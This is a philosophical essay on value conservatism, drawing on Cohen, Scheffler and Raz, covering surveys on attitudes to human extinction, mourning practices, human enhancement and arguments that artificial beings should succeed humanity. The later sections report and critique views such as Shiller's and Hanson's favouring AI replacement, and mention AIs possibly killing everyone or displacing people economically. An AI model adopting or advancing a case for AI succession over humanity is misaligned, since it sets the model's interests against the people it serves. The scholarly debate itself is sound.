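*Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity* reports a survey in which Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked people to choose between a short, populous future and a long, sparse one. For example, a billion people might be alive at a time for 300 years, or a million at a time for 300,000 years. Both futures contain 300 billion years of human life, and the researchers held total happiness constant. People preferred the longer future.

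Scheffler would predict this result, whereas someone trying to maximise welfare should have been indifferent. But participants may have imagined, despite the instructions, that a million people would live more comfortably than a billion. They may also have preferred a long history for its own sake, not because of their present attachments. The researchers planned to study whether knowing that humanity will last gives people a greater sense of personal meaning, which would test Scheffler's explanation more directly.

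Schubert and colleagues used a comparison devised by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes, in which a catastrophe kills no one, 80% of people, or everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first two or the last two. The study counted those who chose the last two as finding extinction uniquely bad. In another version, the catastrophe made people infertile instead of killing them, as in James's novel. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

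| Version | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It makes people infertile | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, but any survivors' descendants would enjoy a utopia | 77% | 67% |

The British sample had 1,251 people and the American sample had 855, divided among these versions and one about zebras. The increase for infertility was not statistically significant in the American sample.

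These results are awkward for Scheffler. If 80% of people became infertile, the rest could still have children, and singing, friendship and cancer research could all continue. If the survival of humanity mattered as much as he thinks, most people should have found the step from 80% to total infertility worse than the step to 80%. But the first step would deprive billions of people of children they might have wanted. Participants also judged how bad the outcomes were, whereas the afterlife conjecture is about how people would live if they knew that nobody would come after them.

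The utopia version shows that people care about how good the future would be, as the welfare view implies. But participants in this version were also told that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture for ever, so some of them may have been responding to the kind of loss Scheffler describes.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people more directly. Across two American samples and one Chinese sample, 66–70% said extinction within a century would be bad, and 21–27% said it would be neither good nor bad. The reasons they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. The first resembles a reason of valuation, but the other two are ordinary moral reasons. When 251 Americans ranked eight social priorities,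 preventing extinction came sixth on average, below healthcare and homelessness but above transport.

Scheffler can explain the low ranking by saying that we take humanity's survival for granted and so don't notice how much depends on it. This is less convincing for these participants, since the median American estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%.

Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the "Afterlife"*, argues that the thought experiment contains a fallacy. Scheffler infers from our calm about our own deaths, and our horror at the infertile world, that in some respects unborn strangers matter more to us than our own survival. Hiller compares this to valuing the supplies of a traveller who crosses a desert with apples, oranges and no water. Both fruits together are worth 110, either one alone is worth 100, and neither is worth nothing. If the traveller loses the apples first, the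 value falls by 10, and losing the oranges then reduces it by another 100. But the oranges are not more valuable than the apples, since the apples would account for the larger loss if the oranges had gone first. Similarly, people in the infertile world have neither long lives nor successors, so we can't infer from their despair which of the two matters more.

Hiller suggests that a fairer test is whether we would give up all future generations if everyone now alive could live for as long as humanity would otherwise have lasted. He suspects that many people would. This objection defeats Scheffler's comparison, but we can care a great deal about successors without caring about them more than about ourselves. It also raises a difficulty for reasons of valuation, because if the members of a choir never died, the singing could continue without anyone new. They would then have a reason to want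 successors only if they loved humanity as a chain of generations.

### Must successors share our values?

Scheffler's reasons also differ in what they require successors to be like. Love of humanity seems to require human beings descended from us, whatever they value. A cancer researcher needs successors who want to avoid cancer, which is a weak requirement. The historian of Bulgaria needs some who care about history, and the singer needs some who sing.

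Crocker (2021), in *Is It Future Generations That Are Important?*, argues that most of the reasons to care about future people depend on culture more than on descent. If aliens kidnapped the residents of Calgary and raised their descendants in total ignorance of life on Earth, we could still wish those descendants well, and perhaps love them as members of our species, but they wouldn't continue anything else we value. Crocker thinks the last elderly humans would regret their extinction less if aliens crash-landed among them and were soon debating whether Hamlet was really mad. He adds that whether artificial intelligence could carry on our culture in the same way depends almost entirely on whether it could be conscious.

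In a footnote to *The Afterlife*, Scheffler says non-human persons might offer "some consolation", but he doubts they would seem as good as the survival of our own species. He also says most of us hope later generations will share our most important values. But we want human beings to survive even though we know their values will change, sometimes in ways we wouldn't welcome.

So successors need not share all our values, but it is less clear how many they must keep. Cholbi suggests that, on Scheffler's view, it may be enough for their values to be causally descended from ours. That seems too weak for reasons of valuation. A society might ban singing because its founders hated their parents' music. Its values would be descended from ours, but that would not reassure someone who values singing.

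Scholarship suggests a better standard, that a practice continues if each generation learns it from the one before and criticises what it has learned by standards it can explain. A scholar from 1700 would find much of what a modern university teaches shocking or false, but scholarship has continued because it was handed down and criticised in this way. Likewise, our successors could sing music we would find ugly, or expect different things of their friends, and still be carrying on singing and friendship.

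In the last of his 2015 Oxford lectures, Scheffler said that human beings are a creative species, always developing new ways of living and new kinds of value. Sustaining humanity therefore means sustaining "the open-ended and unpredictable course of human creative activity". If this creativity is part of what we love about humanity, we can't preserve what we love by fixing our successors' values in advance.

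This is in tension with Scheffler's remark in *The Afterlife* that valuing is "a way of trying to control time". Creative successors might replace singing with something we can't imagine. They might even reject friendship as we reject duelling, and be right to do so. Our love of humanity would still give us a reason to want such people to exist, but our love of friendship would give us a reason to hope that our successors keep valuing it. We can't tell from Scheffler's four reasons which of these should count for more.

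## Can a whole system of values be conserved as a statue can?

Value conservatism may give us a reason to hope that our successors will keep our values, but that depends on what keeping them would mean. Cohen wrote about paintings, buildings and a college, so his argument has to be stretched to cover a whole value system.

Suppose a society mourns each of its dead for a year. The family sits up with the body, singers perform laments at the grave, and the bereaved wear black and stay away from feasts. Most people grieve, and they think badly of anyone who doesn't. Several generations later, their successors are kind to people in life and honour them after death, but feel no grief. When someone dies, they gather to tell the story of that person's life as truthfully as they can, and then share out the tasks the person left unfinished.

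"Our values" could mean three things in this society:

- the things it values, such as its graves, its laments and the memory of particular people
- its practices of valuing them, such as the vigil, the year in black and the grieving itself
- the standards by which it judges, such as the belief that anyone who loved a person will grieve for them.

The successors could keep some of these without the others. They might tend the old graves but never hold a vigil, or hold one every year as a pageant while thinking grief is a mistake.

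### Graves and laments

Cohen's argument applies directly to the things a society values. If the successors wanted to level a fine old graveyard to make room for a slightly finer memorial garden, they would have the same reason to hesitate as the town has with its statue. But they could keep the graveyard without feeling grief, just as curators look after Egyptian coffins without sharing ancient beliefs about the afterlife.

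Laments are even easier to keep, since making a new song seldom requires destroying an old one. So value conservatism, when applied to things, requires little of successors whose values differ from ours.

### The practice of mourning

It is less obvious that a practice can be good for its own sake. Sass includes community traditions among the things we may have reason to keep even when something better could replace them. But perhaps the vigil is only a way of comforting the bereaved, and the society should drop it once something else comforts them better.

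In "The Normativity of Tradition", Scheffler asks what reason a tradition can give anyone to follow it. He begins with a dilemma. If people keep a vigil only because their ancestors did, their reason is a bad one, because if it were good, we would have reason to repeat everything anyone has ever done. But if they keep it because it shows respect for the dead, their reason seems to come from the importance of respect, not from the tradition. Much of the essay is reproduced in *Scheffler*, a teaching page from the University of Notre Dame's God and the Good Life.

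Someone who keeps the vigil only for the respect it expresses treats it as a mere vessel for that respect, much as Cohen's maximisers treat a painting as a mere vessel for value, though Scheffler does not mention Cohen here.

Scheffler answers the dilemma with twelve considerations that can favour keeping a tradition. Some are practical. A family with a shared custom doesn't have to work out what to do in the week of a death, and an old custom may contain more experience than anyone could gain in a lifetime. People may also value a tradition itself, much as they value a cathedral or a library. They may keep it out of loyalty to particular people who cared about it, or because it has shaped their idea of what they stand for.

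Five of the twelve concern time. Scheffler calls us "homeless in time" because we can return to a place but never to a moment. Routines make up for this a little. Someone who orders the same coffee in the same café each morning makes that part of the day their own and feels in touch with other stages of their life. A tradition does this over a longer period. A woman who sits up with her father's body is doing what people did before she was born and, she expects, will do after she dies. She also joins what Scheffler calls a "custodial chain" of people who receive something valuable and pass it on.

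A value conservative needs considerations that would not equally support a better replacement, and most of the twelve seem to fail that test. The successors' gatherings could guide a bereaved family just as well, and after a few centuries they would contain as much experience and offer as much contact with the past. Loyalty and the custodial chain look more promising. A daughter whose grandmother cared about the vigil can't easily show loyalty to her by adopting a ceremony the grandmother never heard of, and the chain breaks if nobody takes over what its members were keeping.

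However, these reasons apply mainly to people inside the tradition, and Scheffler says that non-participants may not share them. The mourners may have reason to carry on the vigil, but successors who grew up telling life stories belong to a different tradition, and loyalty to their own grandparents may give them a reason not to revive the vigil.

Kumar (2018), in *Scheffler, Tradition and Value*, makes the more basic objection that Scheffler may have explained why people follow traditions but has not shown that it is rational to value a tradition for its own sake. A shared day of rest is useful because everyone benefits from resting on the same day, so the custom is a means to something else. Likewise, the experience stored in a tradition helps us only if it improves our judgement about new situations. Kumar acknowledges that Scheffler deliberately left open whether reasons of tradition can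 ever be binding.

The objection is convincing about convenience and stored experience. It seems weaker about loyalty, because a daughter who keeps the vigil for her grandmother's sake isn't using it to get anything. But a critic could reply that the daughter values the grandmother for her own sake and keeps the vigil only to show it.

So practices plausibly have final value, though this is not certain. If they do, Cohen's argument applies to mourning as well as to statues. The rival accounts may apply to it too. People can value a practice or become attached to it, as Scheffler and Quigley require. Nebel mentions a theory on which things can go better or worse for a purposeful activity.

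### What remains when a practice ends

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argues in *The Practice of Value* (2001) that some values exist only if people have, at some time, kept up a practice that sustains them. Operatic excellence did not exist before opera, and it would be odd to say that Haydn discovered an excellence in the string quartet that everyone had overlooked. Raz does not discuss mourning, but mourning well looks like an excellence of the same kind, since what makes a vigil or a lament good depends on customs that people developed.

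On Raz's account, a value needs a practice to come into existence but not to last, so the successors would not destroy a value by ceasing to mourn. The practices that sustained Greek tragedy disappeared long ago, yet we can still recognise its excellence, and people can rediscover a forgotten value from records. But if the successors ceased to mourn, they would no longer realise the value. A novel that nobody will ever read may be a good novel, but Raz thinks its goodness remains unfulfilled.

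This suggests how to apply Cohen's distinction between value and its bearers. When a society stops mourning, mourning well is still an excellence, but a practice in which people achieved it is lost. Good records are almost enough to protect the value, so the conservative should be concerned about the practice.

Raz also thinks the value of people does not depend on any practice. A woman who has died mattered whether or not her society had customs for honouring her. Successors who tell her story truthfully may therefore be responding to the same value as the mourners, in a different way.

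### Why standards are different

Cohen's argument is much weaker when applied to standards. Someone who holds the standard that anyone who loved a person will grieve for them thinks it is correct, and the fact that a standard is ours doesn't make it correct. A village that is fond of its old yardstick can keep it on display, but shopkeepers shouldn't measure cloth with it if it is an inch short.

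Cohen's own evidence from language supports the same conclusion. Nobody can sensibly promise to cherish a thing until a better one comes along, but you can sensibly say you will believe something until you find better evidence for an alternative. A doctor should treat a diagnosis this way. If holding a standard is more like believing than like cherishing, the argument from cherishing gives us no reason to keep a standard once we know of a better one.

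Some standards are only conventions. Black is no more correct for mourning than white, so a society that keeps wearing black makes no mistake. Raz's example is giving flowers for a birthday, which is appropriate partly because other people think it is.

Other standards apply only within a practice. Raz points out that we usually judge things as examples of a kind. A feature that makes a Byzantine church excellent might spoil a Gothic one, yet we can consistently call a church of each kind excellent. Similarly, the mourners could be right about what makes a good vigil, and the successors about what makes a good telling of a life. Anyone who keeps the vigil going will keep its standards too, because people can't hold a good vigil without some idea of what makes one good.

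This does not make it true that everyone who loves a person will grieve for them. That belief applies to the successors as well as the mourners, so it is false if the successors loved people they do not grieve for.

### Better by whose standards?

We have assumed that the successors' values would be better than ours. Since the standards for judging values may change too, we have to ask by which standard the new values are better.

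They might be better by our own standards. Suppose the mourners have always thought that mourning is mainly for remembering the dead truthfully and looking after the family, and they admit that they do both badly. Their eulogies flatter the dead, and the neighbours stop calling by the third month. The successors do both well, so the mourners can see that the new practice is better without giving up any of their standards. Their choice is like the town's, and if practices have final value, they have some reason to keep the old one. By Bader's formula, they should change only if the improvement exceeds the extra weight they give to what exists.

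The successors' values might be better only by the successors' own standards. This is weak evidence that they are better, since almost any society will prefer its own values to the ones it has abandoned. People who had come to enjoy public executions, for example, would think us squeamish. If the new values are worse by our standards, a maximiser who accepts our standards will also oppose the change, so value conservatism adds little. The successors' opinion may still be evidence that we have missed something, especially if they have tried both ways of living, but then the question is whether their values really are better.

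Finally, the successors' values might be better by a standard independent of both societies. Suppose the mourners are wrong to think that grief adds to the honour we do the dead. Then they have no reason to keep believing that the successors are heartless. But they may still have a reason to keep the vigil, because a practice can be good even if its participants misunderstand why. Raz allows for this, since he thinks people can sustain a value while mistaking it for something else that has no value.

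Keeping the practice while dropping the standard would be difficult in real life. People who no longer think grief matters may find the vigil hollow, and if they keep holding it only to preserve it, it may come to resemble a historical re-enactment.

### Is there an independent standard?

Philosophers disagree about whether any standard exists independent of what people value. Cohen's conservatism does not depend on settling that dispute, but the dispute affects how far we can extend his view.

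Moral realists think some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. On this view, the mourners could be wrong about grief, just as people were once wrong about what caused the plague. This makes it very hard for a realist to defend keeping a standard just because it is ours. But a realist can still accept the argument about practices, since it could be one of these moral truths that good existing practices deserve some protection.

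People can believe in objective values without thinking there is one best way to live. Raz defends the objectivity of values but thinks many of them are incompatible, so no society can realise them all. Harcourt (2002), reviewing Raz's *Value, Respect, and Attachment*, describes Raz's view that when practices differ for reasons other than error, we should accept "the legitimacy of difference".

If the vigil and the telling of lives are both good and neither is better, the mourners can keep the vigil without any loss of value. Raz adds that people who have grown used to a valuable arrangement have a good reason not to disturb it. This claim is weaker than Cohen's, because a maximiser can also keep what exists when nothing better is available.

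Anti-realists deny that there are moral truths of the realist's kind. Relativists, for example, think that each society's standards are correct only for that society. (Raz thinks many values depend on practices, but he is not a relativist. In his view, once opera exists, its excellence is real even for societies that have never heard of it.) If relativists are right, the successors' values can be better than ours only by the standards of some society, whether ours, theirs or a third.

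Even if nothing could show that our standards are mistaken, that would not give us a reason to keep them for ever, and nothing could show that the successors' standards are mistaken either.

Anti-realists can also criticise one of their standards by appealing to another. The mourners may care about fairness and realise that it is unfair to despise people for not crying, which harms nobody. They would then see the successors' attitude as an improvement by a standard they already hold. Some anti-realists would go further and count a change as an improvement if we would accept it after enough careful thought. On that view, the mourners might have to give up a standard they still feel sure about.

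### Widows in black

Even if practices have final value, a value system may contain injustice, which Cohen excluded from his conservatism. Suppose the mourners require a widow to wear black for life and forbid her to remarry, while a widower may remarry after a month. The natural reply is that the society should abolish these unequal rules and keep the rest of its mourning practices.

But the good and bad parts of a system of values are not always easy to separate. Raz points out that the practices that create friendship also create forms of betrayal. Likewise, a society that admires long devotion to the dead may find it hard not to look down on a widow who is soon cheerful again.

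Patten (2011) discusses a similar problem about cultures in *Rethinking Culture*. If a culture consists of its members' shared values and some of those values are illiberal, the culture must either keep them or cease to exist. Patten takes this as a reason to reject that definition of culture. He borrows a more hopeful example from the philosopher Will Kymlicka, that of Quebec, whose culture survived the Quiet Revolution of the mid-twentieth century even though its character changed dramatically. The mourners' culture could presumably survive equal treatment for widows too.

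The mourners also have to use their own standards to decide which parts of their system are unjust, so they may miss some injustices. Perhaps the whole town stops work when a rich man dies but carries on when a servant does, and the mourners have never seen anything wrong with this. If it is unjust, Cohen's view does not protect that part of the practice, whether or not they notice. So when the successors complain that a custom wrongs somebody, the mourners should treat the complaint as possible evidence that they have no conservative reason to keep the custom.

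### When has a society stopped mourning?

Value systems change constantly, which makes it hard to say what would count as keeping one. Patten explains that we can't identify a culture by a fixed set of beliefs and values, because the culture would then disappear whenever its members revised one of them, and because people in any large group disagree about them.

It doesn't help much to require only that members share enough values from a list. If the list has twenty values, requiring eighteen would exclude many people who plainly belong, while requiring only eight would admit many outsiders.

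Patten proposes instead that people share a culture when the same formative influences have shaped them, which he calls the social lineage account. It seems to follow that the successors could belong to the mourners' culture, if the mourners' families and schools shaped the people who in turn shaped the successors. This explains how a culture can survive a change in its values, but it also means that we can't tell from a culture's survival whether its values have survived.

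The Philosophical Salon's *How Not to Be Replaced* describes a hypothetical case with no such continuity. Soon after your death, a disease kills most members of your culture. The few survivors lose their land to newcomers who care little for your language, religion or achievements, roughly as happened in the Americas after 1492. Suppose we add that the newcomers hold vigils much like yours. They still would not have kept your practice, because they learned nothing from you.

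Keeping a practice seems to require that people inherit it and that it stays similar enough to its earlier form. This fits Scheffler's view in *Immigration and the significance of culture* (2009) that legitimate preservation consists in creatively extending inherited practices and ideals. That view leaves open how far people can extend a practice before they have replaced it.

Raz thinks a practice can change gradually because its exact standards are often unsettled. People who understand the practice well can therefore interpret it in different and equally good ways. If one interpretation becomes generally accepted, the practice shifts, often without anyone noticing. The early Victorian novel could have become the mid-Victorian novel in this way.

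Suppose the mourners have always disagreed about whether grief or truthful remembrance matters more. If those who favour remembrance slowly win the argument, we can reasonably say that the successors have developed the practice of mourning. But if everyone had agreed that grief was the whole point, the successors have replaced the practice with something else. Many cases will fall in between, as many did with the reforms at All Souls.

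### Songs that nobody understands

Things and practices are also harder to separate than the example of the graves suggests. If people learn a lament only by ear, it will disappear when the last person who knows it dies. So anyone with a reason to keep the laments has an indirect reason to keep people singing them, whether or not the singing has final value.

This reason may not require much. Raz observes that small groups of devotees sometimes keep a practice alive, so a few singers and an archive might be enough. It also favours whoever looks after the valued things best, so if the successors catalogue the songs and mend the graves more carefully than the mourners did, it supports the successors' way of honouring the dead.

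The mourners could answer that keeping a lament is not enough if nobody understands it. For Raz, understanding a value takes imagination and feeling as well as information. Successors who had never grieved might sing every note correctly and still miss much of what the song expresses. Its value would be partly unrealised, like that of the unread novel. This gives the mourners a reason to keep grief itself, and not just its ceremonies. But the successors may miss less than this suggests. Modern audiences appreciate Greek tragedy without believing in Apollo, and people who have felt longing or regret may be able to imagine grief.

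It therefore matters whether the successors can still grieve. If they have only learned not to, a child who hears an old lament might still come to feel what it expresses, but no archive or ceremony will restore a lost capacity. Nebel thought we could reasonably regret the loss of one kind of pleasure even if people felt better overall. Grief is a harder case because it hurts, so anyone who wants later people to remain capable of it has to explain why they should bear the pain.

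## Is there reason to keep humanity as it is if better beings could replace it?

Cohen asked whether we should eliminate envy if genetic manipulation made that possible, a question similar to the one about grief. He wrote that he "would not want to eliminate all of our bad features", because they may belong to the package that makes human beings the particular creatures we cherish. As Pugh and colleagues explain, he argued for keeping human beings roughly as they are both because they have a certain kind of value and because "they are us".

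### Improving people

Opponents of human enhancement (the use of drugs, implants or genetic changes to improve healthy people) often struggle to explain why the results of blind evolution should have special value. Cohen's first reason avoids this problem because it implies that, if evolution had made us different, that other nature would have been the one worth keeping.

The weakest premise is that enhancement would damage something that already exists. Giving a better memory to a girl born next century would alter nobody who exists now. Cohen could answer that humanity persists while its members come and go, as All Souls College does. But then humanity could presumably survive some improvement, as the college survived the introduction of electric light.

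Pugh and colleagues add that we can improve something even if we would never replace it. They imagine Charles, whose envy is ruining his marriage to Charlotte. Therapy has failed, so he takes a drug that makes him less envious. Charlotte still has the same husband, and if the drug works, it conserves their marriage. A drug that slowed ageing would similarly conserve people's hearing and memory.

Kahane, Pugh and Savulescu (2016), in *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement*, turn Cohen's second reason into a separate argument:

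1. We may favour people with whom we share a valuable relationship, as when someone rescues their own mother from a fire before a stranger.
2. People who have never met can share such a relationship if their common history has produced enough good. Hurka defended loyalty to one's country in this way.
3. Human beings share the history in which they developed reason and self-consciousness, and they have produced science, art and a great deal of welfare.
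4. So we may favour humanity, and may refuse to turn our children into "post-humans" even if the change would be better from an impartial point of view.

A shared history gives people reason to favour one another only if it was a good one. Hurka's example is a former SS soldier, whose years with his comrades give him no reason to favour them now. Even a good history gives only a fairly weak reason, perhaps enough to favour rescuing a human being over a friendly alien. But a weak reason may be enough when we choose what sort of beings to create, because a being we never create loses nothing.

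The last step of the argument is the weakest. Post-human children who went to human schools and read human books would inherit the same history. Kahane and colleagues concede that gradual enhancement could transform human nature completely without breaking the continuity that matters. Their argument is therefore a reason against sudden, radical change, but not against a slow change with the same result.

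The philosopher Nicholas Agar bases his argument on what enhanced people would stop caring about. Davies explains in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* that Agar thinks some values hold only for members of a particular species. In the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, aliens turn people into "pod people", who have no emotions and don't miss them. Agar thinks being a pod person isn't objectively bad, but that it would still be a mistake for a human to become one.

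He fears that a radically more powerful brain would change our values in a similar way. A woman who acquired one might find her husband's interests as limited as a child's. If they both acquired one, their interests might diverge.

Davies replies that the argument does not need the claim about species. A young radical may have good reason to avoid becoming a ruthless capitalist like her father, even though ruthless capitalists are human. Without that claim, the weakest premise is Agar's prediction. A couple who love music might lose interest in Bach but go on to enjoy music too complex for us to imagine. The argument also applies only to people who would lose something they care about, so it does not apply to a being built from scratch, which would have no earlier attachments to lose.

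Davies notes that other philosophers, including John Danaher, defend enhancement on conservative grounds. Danaher argues that we ought to keep our present set of values even if another set might be better, and that biomedical enhancement can help us protect it from automation. He is thinking of the value people find in skilled work, in personal achievement, and in government they can understand and take part in. If a hospital buys robot surgeons, its patients may do better, but a human surgeon loses the work that gave her life meaning. Drugs that steadied her hands and reduced her fatigue might benefit the patients and keep her skill useful.

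The first premise is the weaker of the two. Danaher takes it from Cohen without defending it, but Cohen claimed only a limited bias in favour of particular valuable things, which is much less than a duty to keep a whole set of values. The second premise depends on timing. Danaher accepts that automation may advance much faster than enhancement and answers that this makes enhancement more urgent, but it could also mean that enhancement will come too late to help.

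### Better lives in our place

In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), the philosopher Derek Shiller argues that we should eventually let humanity die out and leave the earth's resources to artificial beings. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. We will be able to build artificial minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
2. We will be able to leave out much of what spoils human lives, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing could satisfy.
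3. When we can make the lives of later generations much better without giving up much ourselves, we ought to, even if this changes who those generations are.
4. Land, energy and materials are limited, and they would support better lives if artificial beings had them.
5. So we should arrange for artificial beings to take our place.

Shiller rules out replacing humanity by force or suicide. Humanity could instead die out gradually, with each generation much smaller than the last and artificial successors to keep the final generation company. He claims that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing", but not that refusing would be wrong.

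Shiller supports the third step by comparing it to climate change. Most people think it would be wrong to keep warming the climate for our own gain. But a different policy would lead to different people being born, so we would not have made the people living in the hotter world worse off. If warming the climate is still wrong, Shiller argues, we must have a duty not to choose a future with less well-being. He sees no good reason why we should not also have a duty to choose one with more.

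Some people object that struggle and imperfection give human lives their depth. Shiller replies that we could give artificial beings whatever imperfections make a life better, and that it would be remarkable luck if evolution had given us exactly the right amount of misery. The reversal test relies on similar reasoning. Others object that humanity adds to the world's diversity. Shiller replies that artificial beings could be far more varied, and that we could still keep a few small human communities.

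Shiller accepts that a sceptic might still find something in us that is hard to replace. But when he looks for a valuable feature that artificial beings would lack, the only obvious candidate he finds is naturalness, which he thinks is too arbitrary to count for much. A value conservative would object without naming such a feature, because humanity would be gone even if artificial beings had everything that is good about us, in larger amounts. The third step of Shiller's argument considers only what people alive now would lose. The conservative will say that it overlooks the loss of humanity itself, which could count against the exchange even if the exchange left nobody worse off.

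Scheffler argues that much of what we do depends on people coming after us. This helps the conservative less here, because artificial successors might be enough. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that building such beings could make our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would then continue after ours. However, he doesn't defend our extinction, and people could have artificial successors as well as children.

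### Are artificial beings our descendants?

Robin Hanson, an economist and former AI researcher, argues in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) that artificial beings are "literally our descendants" and that it is a mistake to see them as rivals. He uses "genes" to mean whatever shapes our behaviour and that of those who come after us, and he thinks most of this has been culture for at least ten thousand years. We are now building AIs that express our habits and ideals, from laughter and friendship to markets and law, and he expects them to pass these on to the AIs they build.

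Many people think this stretches the word "descendant". In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson answers that it is a technical term in the general theory of Darwinian selection, which does not require DNA.

*AI is Acceleration* argues that we should treat AIs with unfamiliar values as we treat later human generations whose values are also unfamiliar. Descendants have always gained power over their ancestors and come to hold different values, the paper says, and ancestors have typically made great sacrifices for them anyway. It compares people who side with humans against AIs to someone who wants to ban space travel because settlers in space would one day outnumber the people on Earth. Nobody lives in space yet, so there is no second group to side against.

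Hanson also says that natural selection favours instincts to support our descendants, however much they differ from us. That may explain why people love their grandchildren, but it doesn't show that they ought to love everything that carries on their culture. The definition of "descendant" doesn't show this either, because successors can inherit a practice from us and change it so much that they no longer keep it.

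Much of the dispute is about facts. As Joe Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's argument in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, people who fear future AIs more than future humans think that AIs are more likely to kill everyone, and more likely to have values that would leave the future almost worthless. Hanson denies both claims, so he regards the extra fear as arbitrary favouritism. If either claim is true, the fear is not arbitrary. In a discussion of the *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, a reader similarly objects that people have often had different values from their ancestors, but have seldom had both the power and the wish to exterminate them.

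Even if Hanson is right that human values would change just as much without AI, it doesn't follow that we should welcome both changes, because a conservative could consistently regret them both.

Hanson challenges the conservative further in a conversation with the AI researcher Katja Grace, which Lantz paraphrases in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. He argues that we may not mind losing a song if hip hop survives, hip hop if music survives, or even music if people come to enjoy something equally difficult and expressive. He sees no principled place to stop. Grace answers that we have reason to preserve whatever we value. Her answer seems good enough, because a singer can love both a particular song and music in general, and have some reason to keep each.

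In another of these conversations, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says he would be mostly content with a galaxy full of people who held the values of China in 2000 BC. He sees something consistent in how humans have adapted to their circumstances, and he can broadly accept it. If so, human values may change a great deal and still stay within limits that don't apply to AIs. Hanson replies to this kind of argument that people have been extremely varied, and that companies will make AIs act as if they share our values because customers want them to.

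Some arguments for succession depend less on how good our successors would be than on whether they would last. *A Successor Must be Adaptive* is Faggella's interview with Hanson for a series about what would make a "worthy successor" to humanity. Hanson warned that our civilisation is losing its ability to adapt and will probably give way to a more adaptive one. This is a reason to expect successors but not to prefer them, just as few gardeners want bindweed to replace their flowers, even though it is more adaptive than most of them.

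Critics have also tried to explain why people find succession attractive. According to *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the risks of AI are painful to think about, so people may adopt an ideology that presents our replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. Like the charge of status quo bias against Cohen, this explanation may weaken the evidence for a view without showing that the view is false.

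*Alignment and succession*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes an imaginary enthusiast who would replace a forest with plastic plants that have the same useful properties to a greater degree. A commenter replies that a plastic forest would obviously be worse, and asks what a forest that really was better would be like. The reply is fair, because if we picture our successors as clever machines that feel nothing, a maximiser will object to them as strongly as any conservative. To test whether we have a conservative reason to keep humanity, we have to imagine successors who love, joke and wonder at least as much as we do.

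### People who are already here

Bernard Williams thought that we need no argument for favouring human beings beyond the fact that they are human. In "The Human Prejudice", an essay discussed by Kahane and colleagues, he observes that hearing that there are human beings in a burning building is enough to make us try to save them. Williams doubted that people matter from the point of view of the universe, but thought that they matter to one another. He also distinguished this prejudice from racism, because racists usually either fail to reflect or offer further reasons for their attitude, whereas we treat "that's a human being" as reason enough.

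Kahane and colleagues reply that a racist could also call his reason basic. We have never had to justify our own reason to an outsider, because so far only human beings have been able to understand it. They then change the example so that everyone in the building is permanently unconscious. Most of us would feel much less urgency about saving them. This suggests we care mainly about saving persons, meaning beings with capacities such as self-consciousness, and a conscious artificial being would also be a person.

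Even if Williams was right, his example is about people who already exist. We can agree that we should rescue them without concluding that humanity should go on forever.

The most straightforward objection to replacement is also about people who already exist. They have claims against anyone who would kill them, take their homes or leave them with nothing to live on. Even if artificial beings could make much better use of a town's land, it would be wrong to drive the residents out, just as it would be wrong for a cheerful family to seize a gloomy neighbour's house on the grounds that they would enjoy it more.

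This objection does not depend on value conservatism. Someone who would melt any statue to make a slightly better one can still believe that people have rights. People can also give up their claims, but the conservative reason to keep something valuable would remain. If you freely sell a beautiful house to a developer, the developer does not wrong you by demolishing it, but Cohen would still see some reason to keep it. Such claims also do not favour human beings. Artificial persons would have them as soon as we made them, so we could not simply switch them off if we regretted making them.

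Artificial beings could displace people without violence. If they did every job more cheaply and outbid people for land and energy, many people could lose their income and their influence over government. They might then have fewer children because they couldn't afford to house them. This decline would not be voluntary in the way Shiller's proposal requires, even if it looked like the gentle dying out he describes.

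### If people stopped having children

Suppose instead that everyone is secure and free, and most people prefer not to have children. If each generation is half the size of the one before, a population of eight billion falls below one person after 33 generations, or about a thousand years. Nobody dies early, and nobody loses anything they have a claim to. If nothing came after us, a maximiser who thinks human lives are good would regret our extinction as much as a conservative would. So suppose too that artificial beings with better lives gradually take over the empty cities.

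The maximiser can now be glad about the replacement, while Cohen would still see a reason to want humanity to continue. That reason supports mild measures, such as making it easier to raise children or asking people to consider what is ending. It does not justify making anyone have a child, because reproductive freedom is a matter of justice, and Cohen gave justice priority. The reason also makes regret appropriate, even for an artificial being who reads about us later.

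The rival accounts give less support for keeping humanity. On Nebel's view, we have reason to keep it only if lasting longer is good for humanity itself, and it is unclear whether a species has a good apart from the good of its members. If the reason comes from attachment, it may weaken as the population shrinks. People born into a world of ten thousand human beings might find that number normal and feel closer to their artificial neighbours than to human strangers on another continent.

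Cohen's reason may also require less than it seems to. If the thing to conserve is the species, Shiller's small human communities would be enough. A conservative who wants to conserve more has to appeal to other things that exist now, such as cities, languages and universities, and a few villages could not sustain all of those.

### A very large gain

Cohen's bias was limited, so a large enough improvement should outweigh it. Suppose the earth's resources could support either a human future worth 100 or an artificial one worth 1,000, and the conservative gives humanity an extra weight of 15. Replacing us would gain 900, so by Bader's formula we should accept the replacement, with regret. To block it, the extra weight would have to be at least nine times the value of humanity. If the same proportion applied to statues, the town could accept a new statue only if it was more than ten times as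 good as the old one.

The conservative could say that humanity deserves a much larger proportion than a statue does, because it includes everyone we love and makes every other human achievement possible. That may be right, but much of the argument's force comes from love and the claims of living people, which don't depend on Cohen's bias. Kahane and colleagues likewise say that we may put humanity before a more valuable civilisation only up to a point.

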